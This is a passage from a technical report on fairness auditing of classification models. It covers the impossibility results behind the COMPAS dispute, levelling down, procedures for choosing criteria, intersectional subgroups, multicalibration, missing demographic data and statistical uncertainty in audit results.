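Model 1 comes closer to demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Model 2 is better only on accuracy, where it has the higher minimum and the smaller gap. These counts are not enough to assess the other criteria. Calibration requires the scores, individual fairness requires a measure of distance between applicants, and counterfactual fairness requires causal assumptions.

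Model 2's PPV, the share of people it advances who are qualified, is 92% in group B but only 75% in group A. Half of each group is qualified, so unequal base rates cannot explain the gap. One would expect such a gap if group B faced a higher threshold, but a difference in how the scores are spread could also produce it, so the auditor should check the thresholds.

### Why the criteria conflict

When base rates differ, some gaps are unavoidable. For a group of N people with base rate p, TPR and FPR denote the true and false positive rates.

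1. The group has p × N qualified people, and the model advances TPR × p × N of them.
2. For every correct positive prediction there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV.
3. The number of false positives is therefore TPR × p × N × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.
4. Dividing by the number of unqualified people, (1 − p) × N, gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose the PPV is 75% and the true positive rate is 80% in both groups. If half of group A is qualified, its false positive rate must be 1 × 1/3 × 0.8, or 26.7%. If a fifth of group B is qualified, its false positive rate must be 1/4 × 1/3 × 0.8, or 6.7%. A change to the model can equalise these two rates only if it also changes the PPV or the true positive rate.

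*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain the dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica investigated. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Both claims were correct, and they are compatible because the groups had different base rates. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPVs and equal true positive rates, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The rest of the difference reflects COMPAS's higher true positive rate for Black defendants.

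Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They required calibration in the strict sense and two equal averages across groups: the average score of people in the positive class (m₁) and that of people in the negative class (m₀).

1. Strict calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate.
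2. That average is also p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀.
3. Subtracting one group from the other gives (p_A − p_B) × (m₁ − m₀) = p_A − p_B.
4. If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every positive person scores 1 and every negative person scores 0.

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore allow two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction. The perfect prediction exception is slightly wider under Chouldechova's identity, because a model with no false positives has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, even if it misses half of the qualified people in each.

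Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds when groups have different base rates. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, their selection rates differ by (p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR), where p_A and p_B are the base rates. For example, with base rates of 50% and 20%, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, the model selects 45% of one group and 24% of the other. The difference disappears only if the model selects unqualified people as often as qualified ones. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, 2026) therefore advises checking base rates before relying on demographic parity.

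### How much the conflict matters in practice

These proofs concern exact equality, which few auditors demand. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed small differences in false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV, and found many models within those margins on five real data sets. Such models were easier to find when the decision-maker had few places to fill.

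The identity helps explain this. Suppose a stricter hiring model has a PPV of 90% and a true positive rate of 60% in both groups. If the groups' base rates are 50% and 20%, their false positive rates are 6.7% and 1.7%. The gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 5, which many auditors would accept, but the model now misses 40% of qualified people. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that near-equality requires conditions close to one of their exceptions. A selective model can come close enough to the "no false positives" exception to meet a practical limit.

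However, one false positive rate is still four times the other. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* notes that even the choice between a difference and a ratio can affect the result. Here, the conflict disappears if the rates are compared by difference but remains if they are compared by ratio.

Other ways around the conflict change the problem instead of the tolerance. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who decide whether to comply with a rule partly because of how a classifier will treat them. It shows that a policy can equalise base rates by changing people's incentives, which makes equal error rates and predictive parity compatible. If complying is generally harder for one group, the policy has to attach different stakes to the decision for each group, which many people would call unfair. *An Accounting Identity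 for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes earlier work that combines a calibrated score with equal error rates in the decisions based on it, by imposing the two requirements at different stages. It also shows that the impossibility result for yes-or-no outcomes does not always extend to predictions of quantities.

Adding criteria does not let an audit certify a model as fair. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of criteria and still fail another one, even with equal base rates. However, their definition of a criterion is broad enough to include any average that differs between the groups, and nobody would complain about most of those. The theorem is a good reason to say which criteria a model passed instead of calling it "fair", but it doesn't make every criterion equally important.

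### Levelling down, and why a gap needs a minimum beside it

A parity criterion requires two numbers to match but sets no minimum for them, so a developer can satisfy it by lowering the higher one. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate this with an imaginary lung-cancer screening model that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it detects 85% of future cancers in white patients and 65% in Black patients. The developer first flags more Black patients whose results are uncertain, which raises their detection rate to 75% but causes more false alarms. Raising it further would cause more false alarms than the clinic can accept. The developer could still achieve equal opportunity by lowering the rate for white patients to 75%, but the model would then miss ten more of every hundred cancers in white patients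 without helping any Black patient.

Fairness software tends to move in this direction because it searches for the most accurate model that satisfies the parity constraint. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these. The most accurate solution therefore usually raises one group's rate and lowers the other's until they meet. Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They acknowledge that the pattern alone doesn't show that the losses were avoidable. If an employer has 50 interview slots, giving more to one group means giving fewer to another, and that is not levelling down as they define it.

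One proposal is to set a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. On census income data, raising the minimum selection rate increased the lower group's rate until it matched the higher group's, and then both rose together. This result comes only from training data and relied on a separate threshold for each group, which US employers probably could not use for race or sex. A minimum selection rate also needs a limit on errors or on the number of people selected, since a model can meet the minimum by selecting everyone.

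Worst-group accuracy is a minimum of this kind, so levelling down does not improve a model's score under a minimax goal. Narrowing a gap does not improve the score by itself either, as three invented screening models show.

| Model | Cancers detected, group A | Cancers detected, group B | Gap | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 70% |
| Y | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 70% |
| Z | 85% | 80% | 5 points | 80% |

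An auditor who looked only at the gap would choose Y, even though it detects fewer cancers than X in one group and no more in the other. The minimum alone would not distinguish X from Y. Requiring at least 75% in each group and a gap of at most ten points leaves only Z.

Even with both limits, a model that detected 99% and 81% would fail on the gap, although it is better than Z for both groups. When one person's gain doesn't harm anyone else, as with accurate diagnosis, the developer should respond to a large gap by explaining it and doing more work on the worse-served group, rather than lowering the 99%. A firm limit on the gap makes more sense for interviews or loans, where applicants compete with each other.

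Levelling down can occasionally serve a purpose. When Benton County, Oregon, faced a lawsuit over extending marriage to same-sex couples, it suspended all marriage licences until the courts ruled. Supporters saw this as a temporary step towards equal marriage. Mittelstadt and colleagues think such justifications seldom apply to machine learning, where developers rarely say what levelling down is meant to achieve.

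### One threshold, equal errors or corrected outcomes

Researchers also disagree about what fairness requires. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue for estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applying one threshold to everyone. For pretrial detention, the threshold is the cost of detaining someone divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a violent crime is worth four times the cost of a detention, a judge should detain anyone whose risk is at least 25%.

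Corbett-Davies and Goel object to equal error rates mainly because groups with different distributions of risk will have different error rates under any single threshold. In the Broward County data, the best way to equalise false positive rates would be to replace the 25% threshold with 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. Judges would then detain some white defendants with a 20% risk and release some Black defendants with a 30% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that the resulting crimes would fall mostly on Black communities. They also show that a developer could equalise the rates by making the scores for Black defendants barely better than guessing.

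On this view, a protected attribute sometimes belongs in the model. Women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a score that ignored sex overstated women's risk. The argument does not rest on calibration alone, because calibrated scores can still leave out useful information. A bank could score applicants only by postcode, and its scores would be calibrated if Black and white residents of each area defaulted equally often. But it could then reject creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with many defaults, by ignoring information that could have helped them.

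People who favour equal error rates focus on those harmed by the errors. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if people without the predicted outcome get higher risk scores in one group than in another, they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Chouldechova calculates how unequal error rates could affect sentencing. Suppose defendants classified as high-risk serve 12 months and others serve 2, and the false positive rate is 40% in one group and 20% in the other. Even if the score is equally reliable for both groups, people in the first group who would not have reoffended serve an average of two months longer than those in the second, which is the ten-month difference in sentence multiplied by the 20-point difference in rates.

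A third position is that decisions should help correct past injustice. A model that reproduces the labels perfectly satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity, so these criteria do not correct any injustice in the labels. Demographic parity generally requires changing such a model's decisions. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a college that admits only people with a degree from a male-only school, where treating all applicants alike preserves the past exclusion of women. Bell and colleagues cite work on deliberately over-representing a marginalised group in a programme that offers help.

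Demographic parity falls short as a remedy because it doesn't specify which members of a group to select. A lender could satisfy it by approving people who cannot repay, and much of the harm would fall on them. In a later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) accept that diversity can be a legitimate goal but argue for pursuing it directly. In their model of college admissions, several popular criteria lead to a class both less diverse and less well prepared than the college could have admitted. They also prove that one prominent criterion would require the college to give every applicant the same chance of admission.

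The case for a single threshold seems strongest when the label is trustworthy, errors cause about the same harm to everyone, and places are not scarce. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge these limits and note that arrest records may overstate reoffending among Black people. The argument is much weaker for a hiring model trained on recruiters' verdicts, because even an accurate score only predicts a recruiter's approval. Equal opportunity measured against the same verdicts has the same problem. An employer using such a model should look at selection rates and an independent measure of ability before treating either argument as decisive.

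### A procedure for choosing

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) matches fairness criteria to the harm an error causes. The first three rows below follow that work, and the last two apply the same reasoning to examples from earlier in this report.

| Use | Main harm | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Screening test that leads to a second look | Missing someone who needs attention | Equal false negative rates, which is the same as equal opportunity |
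| Detention before trial | Holding someone who would not have offended | Equal false positive rates |
| Risk score that a doctor reads with one threshold | Misreading the score for one group | Calibration |
| Speech transcription | Any error | Minimum accuracy for each group, with the gap |
| Shortlisting for jobs | Overlooking qualified people, or shutting out a group | Equal opportunity and selection rates |

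An auditor can then proceed as follows:

1. Write down the harm, who suffers it and which error causes it. If a system causes several harms, choose a criterion for each. In the credit study described earlier, Luo and colleagues found that only six of 26 participants used the same measure for every feature they checked.
2. Decide whether the label is reliable enough for criteria that depend on it. If not, use a better label or give more weight to selection rates.
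3. Look up the base rates and check that the criteria are compatible.
4. Set a minimum for every group as well as a limit on the gap.
5. State whether the limit is a difference or a ratio, and translate it into people. If 2,000 qualified members of group B apply each year, a five-point gap in true positive rates means 100 more rejections than they would have had at group A's rate.
6. Record the reasons, the criteria rejected, who decided and the date, before anyone calculates results on the test data.
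7. Report every group's rates afterwards, including those for the criteria not chosen.

The third step can save a lot of wasted effort. Suppose an employer wants an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and gaps of no more than five percentage points in both true and false positive rates. Half of group A's applicants are qualified, compared with 20% of group B's. If the model advances 80% of A's qualified applicants, the employer can meet all three limits only by also advancing at least 27.5% of A's unqualified applicants and 32.5% of B's. The employer may prefer to relax one of the limits, and it can find this out before training a model.

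Fixing the limits early, as the draft European standard prEN 18283 also requires, keeps an employer from choosing them to fit the results. With a limit of five points on the gap in true positive rates, both hiring models fail, because Model 1's gap is eight points and Model 2's is 24. An employer that had not yet chosen a limit might see Model 1's gap and set the limit at ten so that the model passes. If the employer has a good reason to change the limit later, the report should give both limits and the reason.

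Reporting the other measures also guards against a fix that only appears to remove a disparity. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalise base rates. Traditional measures then suggested parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about ten percentage points when they used data from an audit study.

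Some complaints will not fit any of these formulas. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 18 participants produced 47 criteria, 18 of which were new and concerned the process rather than the outcome. An auditor who records only statistical criteria would leave these out.

### More than two classes or groups

Many systems choose among several outcomes, such as a triage model that sorts patients into "urgent", "soon" and "routine". For these systems, demographic parity naturally extends to comparing the share of each group that the model assigns to each class, and equalized odds extends to comparing how often each kind of mistake occurs in each group. Grazioso and colleagues report the largest gap they find across all classes and all pairs of groups.

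A common shortcut is to merge classes until only two remain. Grazioso and colleagues tested it on census data with three classes based on income and education. The largest gap between men and women in the share placed in any class was 32.3 points. When they merged the same predictions into two classes, "low income and low education" and everyone else, the gap was 4.9 points. Across their experiments, merging classes understated gaps by as much as 40 points and occasionally overstated them.

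For demographic parity, an auditor can avoid most of the problem by testing each class against the rest and reporting the largest gap. This is less reliable for equalized odds, because merging classes also merges different mistakes. Labelling an urgent patient "soon" or "routine" would count as the same mistake, "not urgent", though "routine" could be far more dangerous. Grazioso and colleagues predicted whether students dropped out, stayed enrolled or graduated, and measured the equalized odds gap across groups defined by gender and international status. The gap was 61 points with all three classes, at most 45 when they merged classes in the same model's predictions, and at most 56 when they merged classes before training.

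With more than two groups, the auditor has to say what each group is compared with. Ten groups make 45 pairs, and the largest gap among them may be much wider than any group's distance from the average. Adding a group can widen the largest gap or lower the minimum across groups, but it can never narrow the gap or raise the minimum. A developer who drops a group after seeing the results can therefore turn a failure into a pass without changing the tolerance, so the auditor should fix the list of groups at the same time as the limits.

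## Forming groups and telling real gaps from noise

The groups an audit compares determine which gaps it can find. An employer that compares men with women, and Black applicants with white applicants, may find no gap while its model rejects most Black women. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) calls this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, and notes that it can happen by accident.

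Suppose a hiring model assesses 100 applicants from each of four groups, and half of each group is qualified.

| | Black men | Black women | White men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, model advances | 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Unqualified, model advances | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

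The model selects 50% of Black applicants, white applicants, men and women, so the impact ratios for race and sex are both 1.0. The true positive rate is also the same for each group, at 70%. But across the four intersectional groups, defined by race and sex together, the impact ratio is 0.25.

Worst-group accuracy is 70% whether the employer groups applicants by race, by sex or by both, so adding intersectional groups would not help a developer who reports only accuracy. Worst-group accuracy falls to 40% when the employer also splits the groups by label.

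The number of groups grows quickly as attributes are added. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups for a European audit that covers three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, but not age. An employer with 10,000 applicants would have about four people per group on average.

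Auditors cannot demand equal treatment for every conceivable group because, as Kearns and colleagues note, any imperfect model fails the group made up of the people it misclassified. Auditors have to define groups by characteristics they chose before seeing the errors.

### Searching for groups nobody listed

Kearns and colleagues turn the search for badly treated groups into a prediction problem. An auditor could apply the idea as follows:

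1. Record each person's protected attributes and the model's decision, and leave out everything else.
2. Train a second model to predict the decisions from the protected attributes alone.
3. Compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the more common decision. If it does better, the people for whom it predicts "advance", or those for whom it predicts "reject", form a group with an unusual selection rate.
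4. Measure that group's selection rate again on new data, because a search through many groups will find some gaps by luck.

To look for gaps in false positive rates, the auditor uses only people with a negative label.

In the example, the hiring model advances half of all applicants, so guessing its decisions at random is right 50% of the time. A second model that predicts "advance" only for Black men and white women is right 80% of the time. In general, if the overall selection rate is 50% and a group with a share α of applicants has a selection rate that differs from 50% by β, some rule can predict the decisions correctly at least 50% + αβ of the time. For Black women, α is 0.25 and β is 0.30, so that minimum is 57.5%.

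The gaps the search finds depend on the kind of second model. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression for this step in experiments on crime data with 18 protected attributes. With race and sex as separate inputs, linear regression would find nothing in the table above, because neither attribute alone is associated with the decisions. An auditor who uses linear regression should add inputs that combine attributes, such as race and sex together.

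No fast method is likely to find every gap. Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient general solution, even when the groups are simple combinations of attributes. In *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) studied groups defined by whether a weighted sum of features exceeds a cut-off, where the features follow a bell curve. They found an efficient approximate method for cut-offs of zero, but showed that no efficient method can guarantee a useful result for arbitrary cut-offs under standard cryptographic assumptions. Progress has come mostly on lists of groups short enough to check one by one, according to *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026).

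These results matter less for an employer with four attributes that each take only a few values, since a computer can check every combination in seconds. An auditor who searches a much larger collection of groups and finds no gap should report only that the search found none.

Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, because small groups give unreliable estimates. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for minorities. With a limit of 0.01 on the product, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population passes even if the model rejects all its members and accepts everyone else. A developer could also pass the audit by collecting less data on a badly served group. It seems better to leave the gap unweighted and report the uncertainty separately.

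### Multicalibration

Calibration has a similar weakness. Like the bank that scored applicants only by postcode, a lender can give everyone in a poor community the same calibrated score and so overlook the people who would repay. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration to prevent this. For every group S in a large collection and every score v, it requires

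| average outcome among members of S who score v − v | ≤ α

where α is the permitted error. The collection can include every group that a small decision tree could pick out from people's records, such as members of the community with steady jobs and no missed payments. The groups may overlap and need not involve a protected attribute.

A developer can achieve multicalibration by correcting scores repeatedly. Suppose only 45% of older women who score 0.6 have a positive label. The developer lowers those women's scores to 0.45, looks for the next group with an error larger than α, and continues until none remains. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that these corrections need not make the predictions less accurate overall.

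In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe a calibration method that Meta uses in hundreds of models. They argue that earlier methods for calibrating scores within groups saw little use partly because developers struggled to define the groups. With MCGrad, developers only have to list the features that matter. It trains decision trees on those features and the model's score, corrects the score, and repeats until performance on held-out data stops improving. In live tests on 27 models, it significantly outperformed a standard calibration method on 24. These tests measured predictive performance, not the treatment of protected groups, so they are better evidence that the method is practical than that it makes decisions fairer.

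Some models are nearly multicalibrated without any correction. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports one data set where ordinary training left little multicalibration error to correct, but on the others correction reduced the error further.

Multicalibration needs a lot of data. For methods that search the groups with a standard learning routine instead of listing them all, Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, shows that the number of examples needed grows roughly with 1/α³, where α is the permitted error, so halving α takes about eight times as many examples. An outside auditor may also need more computation than the developer, because for some collections of groups, measuring how far a model falls short of multicalibration takes more computation than training a multicalibrated one.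 Okoroafor shows that an auditor can efficiently check a stricter version, which lets the worst-treated group differ from score to score. A model that passes this check is also multicalibrated in the ordinary sense, but a model that fails it may be too.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed multicalibration to address bias that arises in training, but it does not correct bias already in the data, such as recruiters' unfair judgments.

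### Groups for measuring and groups for repair

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a developer finds a gap between men and women, retraining the model with men and women as the groups can fail or make matters worse.

The experiments are modeled on a real case in which a model for reading chest X-rays was more accurate for one sex. Rebalancing the training data by sex did not help. Researchers later found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that men and women had them at different rates. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

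Alloula and colleagues recreated this pattern in four collections: digits, chest X-rays, celebrity faces and online comments. A misleading cue matched the label for 95% of one group and 80% of the other in training, but only half the time in testing. In the X-ray collection, the groups were men and women and the cue was a pacemaker. The researchers trained 306 models, using ordinary training and four repair methods, and varied the groups each repair method used. The table gives average results for two repair methods, group DRO and resampling (which balances the groups in each training batch). The accuracy figures always compare the groups that originally had the gap, such as men and women.

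| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse-served group | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The groups with the gap | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Cue and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Cue, label and the groups with the gap | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

The differences among the top three rows are small enough to be chance, but the improvement in the last two is much larger. Balancing men and women leaves the cue as closely tied to the label as before. Grouping by cue and label gives more weight to examples where the cue is wrong, so the model learns not to rely on it. Across all four methods, using the groups with the gap lowered overall test performance in 10 of 16 experiments.

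An auditor should therefore keep measuring the gap between men and women, but also ask the developer what caused it. The statement "we retrained for sex" does not show that the gap was fixed. However, the experiments cover only misleading cues that the researchers had planted and so already knew. A gap caused by too few examples of one group might respond differently.

Splitting the groups more finely made little difference in these experiments, which is reassuring for developers unsure how detailed to make their categories. Group DRO and resampling also tolerated some errors in the group labels. They performed worse once more than 10% of the labels were wrong, but still better than ordinary training.

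### When demographic data is missing

Wrong or missing group labels are a bigger problem for measurement. Tomar notes that organisations may never have collected demographic data, people may decline to provide it, and records may be inconsistent.

Self-report is usually the best source, especially for attributes such as ethnicity that depend on how people describe themselves. The employer should explain why it is asking, let people decline, and keep the answers away from recruiters. People who expect discrimination may be less willing to answer, so the auditor should compare selection rates for people who answered and those who did not.

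When asking is impossible, American auditors often infer race from surnames and addresses. They start with the racial make-up of people with a given surname and update it with the applicant's neighbourhood:

P(race given surname and area) is proportional to P(race given surname) × P(area given race)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. The applicant's area is home to 1 in 1,000 of the country's Black residents and 4 in 1,000 of its white residents. Multiplying the two figures for each race gives 0.0006 for Black and 0.0016 for white, so the chance that the applicant is Black is 0.0006 ÷ 0.0022, or 27%. The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives.

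Errors in inferring people's groups distort the measured gap. Suppose an employer selects 40% of 1,000 Black applicants and 60% of 1,000 white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.67. If the inference assigns a random fifth of each group to the other, the measured rates are 44% and 56%, and the ratio rises to 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

Errors that are not random can exaggerate the gap instead. Black applicants from wealthier, mostly white areas may be more likely to be selected and also more likely to be misclassified as white. If the employer selects 60% of the misclassified Black applicants and 40% of the misclassified white ones, with the same overall rates as before, the measured rates are 36% and 64%. The auditor cannot tell from the inferred groups alone which kind of error has occurred, but self-reported race from a random sample of applicants would help.

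Auditors can put bounds on a disparity without guessing anyone's group. Suppose an employer selects 250 of 500 men, 170 of 400 women, and 10 of 100 applicants whose sex it does not know. Leaving out the unknown applicants gives selection rates of 50% for men and 42.5% for women, a ratio of 0.85. If all 100 unknown applicants are women, the women's rate falls to 36% and the ratio to 0.72.

The ratio is even lower in the worst case for women, where the ten selected people are men and the other 90 are women. The rates are then 260 of 510 men and 170 of 490 women, and the ratio is 0.68. If instead the ten are women and the 90 are men, women have a slightly higher rate than men, and the ratio of women's rate to men's is 1.04. The true ratio must lie between 0.68 and 1.04, so an auditor cannot tell from these data whether the employer meets the four-fifths rule.

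The auditor can also work out what would change the conclusion. If women and men among the 100 had the same 10% selection rate, the ratio would drop below 0.8 once about two thirds of them were women. Contacting a random sample of the 100 may then be enough to tell whether the share of women is that high. Calculating the bounds takes very little work, so there is little reason to report 0.85 alone.

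### Sampling error

Even complete records describe only the people in the test, and another set of applicants would give slightly different figures. If a model is right about a share p of n people, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the model's true accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8 points for 100 people and 16 points for 25, so halving it takes four times as many people. For the difference in accuracy between two groups of 100, both at about 80%, the margin is 11 points.

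Some rates have wider margins of error because they are calculated from only part of the group. If 20 of 100 members are qualified, the true positive rate is calculated from those 20, and a true positive rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points.

The formula is unreliable for very small groups and for rates near 0% or 100%. If a model is right about all ten members of a group, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though a model with a true accuracy of 75% would get all ten right about once in 18 tries.

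*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) therefore chooses its method by group size. It compares a group's selection rate with everyone else's. If the group and everyone else each include at least 30 people who were selected and 30 who were rejected, it uses a formula similar to the one above. Otherwise it simulates many pairs of selection rates that are plausible given the data, calculates the gap for each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval.

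They also calculate when a group is too small to show a disadvantage. If a model rejects half of all applicants, a group of ten shows a disadvantage only if at least nine are rejected. If the model rejects 90%, a group must have at least 35 members, all of them rejected, to show one. An employer that rejects most applicants could therefore treat a small minority very badly for years before a test of selection rates detected it. Combining several years of applications would help, as long as the model and the applicants had not changed much.

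Worst-group accuracy also tends to be underestimated, because it is the lowest of several uncertain figures. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of twelve groups, and the auditor tests 160 people per group. Some groups will score above 80% by chance and others below, so the lowest score will average about 75%, and the gap between the highest and lowest will average about ten points. With more groups or fewer people in each, the lowest score would average even less.

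Choosing among models can make worst-group accuracy look too high. If a developer tries 20 models and keeps the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a test, that score is probably partly due to luck and is likely to fall on new data. The auditor should ask for a result from data that nobody used to choose the model.

### Correcting for many comparisons

An auditor who tests 20 independent groups at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if no real gap exists. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 12 groups of 160 people each and 80% accuracy, this widens each group's margin of error from about 6 percentage points to 9. The correction reduces false alarms but makes real gaps harder to detect.

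Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, offer a less wasteful method for groups that overlap. In simplified form:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test data, allowing the same person to appear more than once.
2. Calculate how far each group's result in the new sample differs from its original result, scaled for the size of the group.
3. Record the largest of these differences.
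4. Repeat many times, and find the value that 95% of the recorded differences do not exceed.
5. Use that value to set every group's margin.

In large samples, there is a 95% chance that all the resulting bounds hold at once. An auditor can use these bounds to certify that a model performs adequately in every listed group.

To find problems, Cherian and Candès use a looser guarantee, because wrongly flagging a gap does less harm than wrongly certifying a model. They limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. They applied this to COMPAS scores for 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, sex and age, looking for false positive rates more than five points above the average. They set the limit at 10%, so an auditor who flagged ten groups should expect at most about one mistake. That standard is reasonable for deciding where to investigate, but weak for concluding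 that the model mistreats any particular group.

### Why "no significant gap" does not show equality

A test may find no significant gap because the gap is small or because the group is small. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two tests that handle this uncertainty in opposite ways. Suppose an auditor requires at least 70% accuracy in every group. The "optimist" test passes the model unless the data show that some group falls below 70%, while the "pessimist" test passes it only if the data show that every group is above 70%. Both tests use a one-sided margin of error, so the multiplier is 1.64 instead of 1.96.

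| Result in one group | Range | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 25 correct (60%) | 44% to 76% | Pass | Fail |
| 20 of 25 correct (80%) | 67% to 93% | Pass | Fail |
| 800 of 1,000 correct (80%) | 78% to 82% | Pass | Pass |
| 600 of 1,000 correct (60%) | 57% to 63% | Fail | Fail |

The optimist's test gives developers a reason to collect less data. A developer with poor results for a group of 1,000 could pass by testing only 25 of its members. The pessimist's test gives the developer a reason to collect more, and at 80% accuracy, testing 44 people would be enough to pass. Like the pessimist's test, the draft European standard on bias places the burden on the provider.

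A developer could fairly reply that it cannot find 44 people for each of 2,592 groups, and that collecting so much sensitive data would invade privacy. For groups below that size, an auditor can report a third result, "not shown", with the number of people and the interval. Readers can then tell which groups the fairness claim covers.

### How much an audit changes when someone repeats it

Tomar tested how missing demographic data and chance affect an audit's recommendation. The experiments used US census records to predict income, employment, public health insurance and whether people had moved. For each of these four tasks, Tomar split the records into training and test data in 28 ways, by year or by state, and ran the audit on each split with five different random seeds, giving 560 combinations of task, split and seed.

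In each audit, a fixed rule chose among five methods: ordinary training, two ways of blending records, reweighting the training data, and setting separate thresholds for each group to equalize odds. Tomar repeated the choice under four criteria, including worst-group accuracy. The audits first used race and sex labels for everyone, then for only some people, from 80% down to none. In some versions, minorities lost more of their labels than the majority did.

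Hiding labels changed the recommended method less often than changing the random seed did. Hiding labels changed it in 37.3% of comparisons, while two audits with complete labels that differed only in their seed disagreed 53.8% of the time. Disagreement between these reruns was especially common when the rule chose by worst-group accuracy (66.1%, compared with 33.6% for demographic parity).

Tomar acknowledges a flaw in this comparison. A new seed also changed which records the audit sampled, whereas hiding labels did not, so the 53.8% includes more sources of variation. The results support only the conclusion that hiding labels changed the recommendation less often than repeating the whole audit did. When the audit had no labels at all, recommendations changed in 60.2% of comparisons, but three of the five methods then produced identical predictions, and the tie was broken by name. Counting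 identical methods as one lowered the figure to 43.7%.

None of this shows that auditors can manage without demographic data, because Tomar hid the labels only from the training and repair methods and always used everyone's true race and sex to measure the results. An auditor who lacks those labels still needs self-reports, careful inference or bounds.

The experiments also tested whether improvements for single attributes concealed harm at intersections. When a method narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one point, a gap across race-and-sex groups widened or the lowest accuracy among them fell in 69.9% of cases. Reruns of ordinary training produced the same pattern in 55.0% of cases, so chance explained much of it. Separate thresholds had by far the highest rate, 94.2%, but few of those cases kept overall accuracy within one point of ordinary training. Among those that did, the rate was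 61.7%, which is too close to 55.0% to show a real difference.

Separate thresholds narrowed the intersectional equalized odds gap by 8.7 points, but overall accuracy fell by 13.3 points, matching the drop in worst-group accuracy. Tomar classes this as levelling down, because the worst-off group did not lose more than everyone else. Part of the loss arose because the thresholds were tuned for balanced accuracy, the average of a group's accuracy on positive and negative cases, while the other methods were tuned for ordinary accuracy. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points in the worst-off group.

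When separate thresholds lowered worst-group accuracy, the worst-off group also differed from the one under ordinary training 73.4% of the time. But it changed in 58.4% of plain reruns too, so the method accounts for only about 15 percentage points of that figure. Before naming one group as the worst served, an auditor should check whether the same group is worst off in a rerun.

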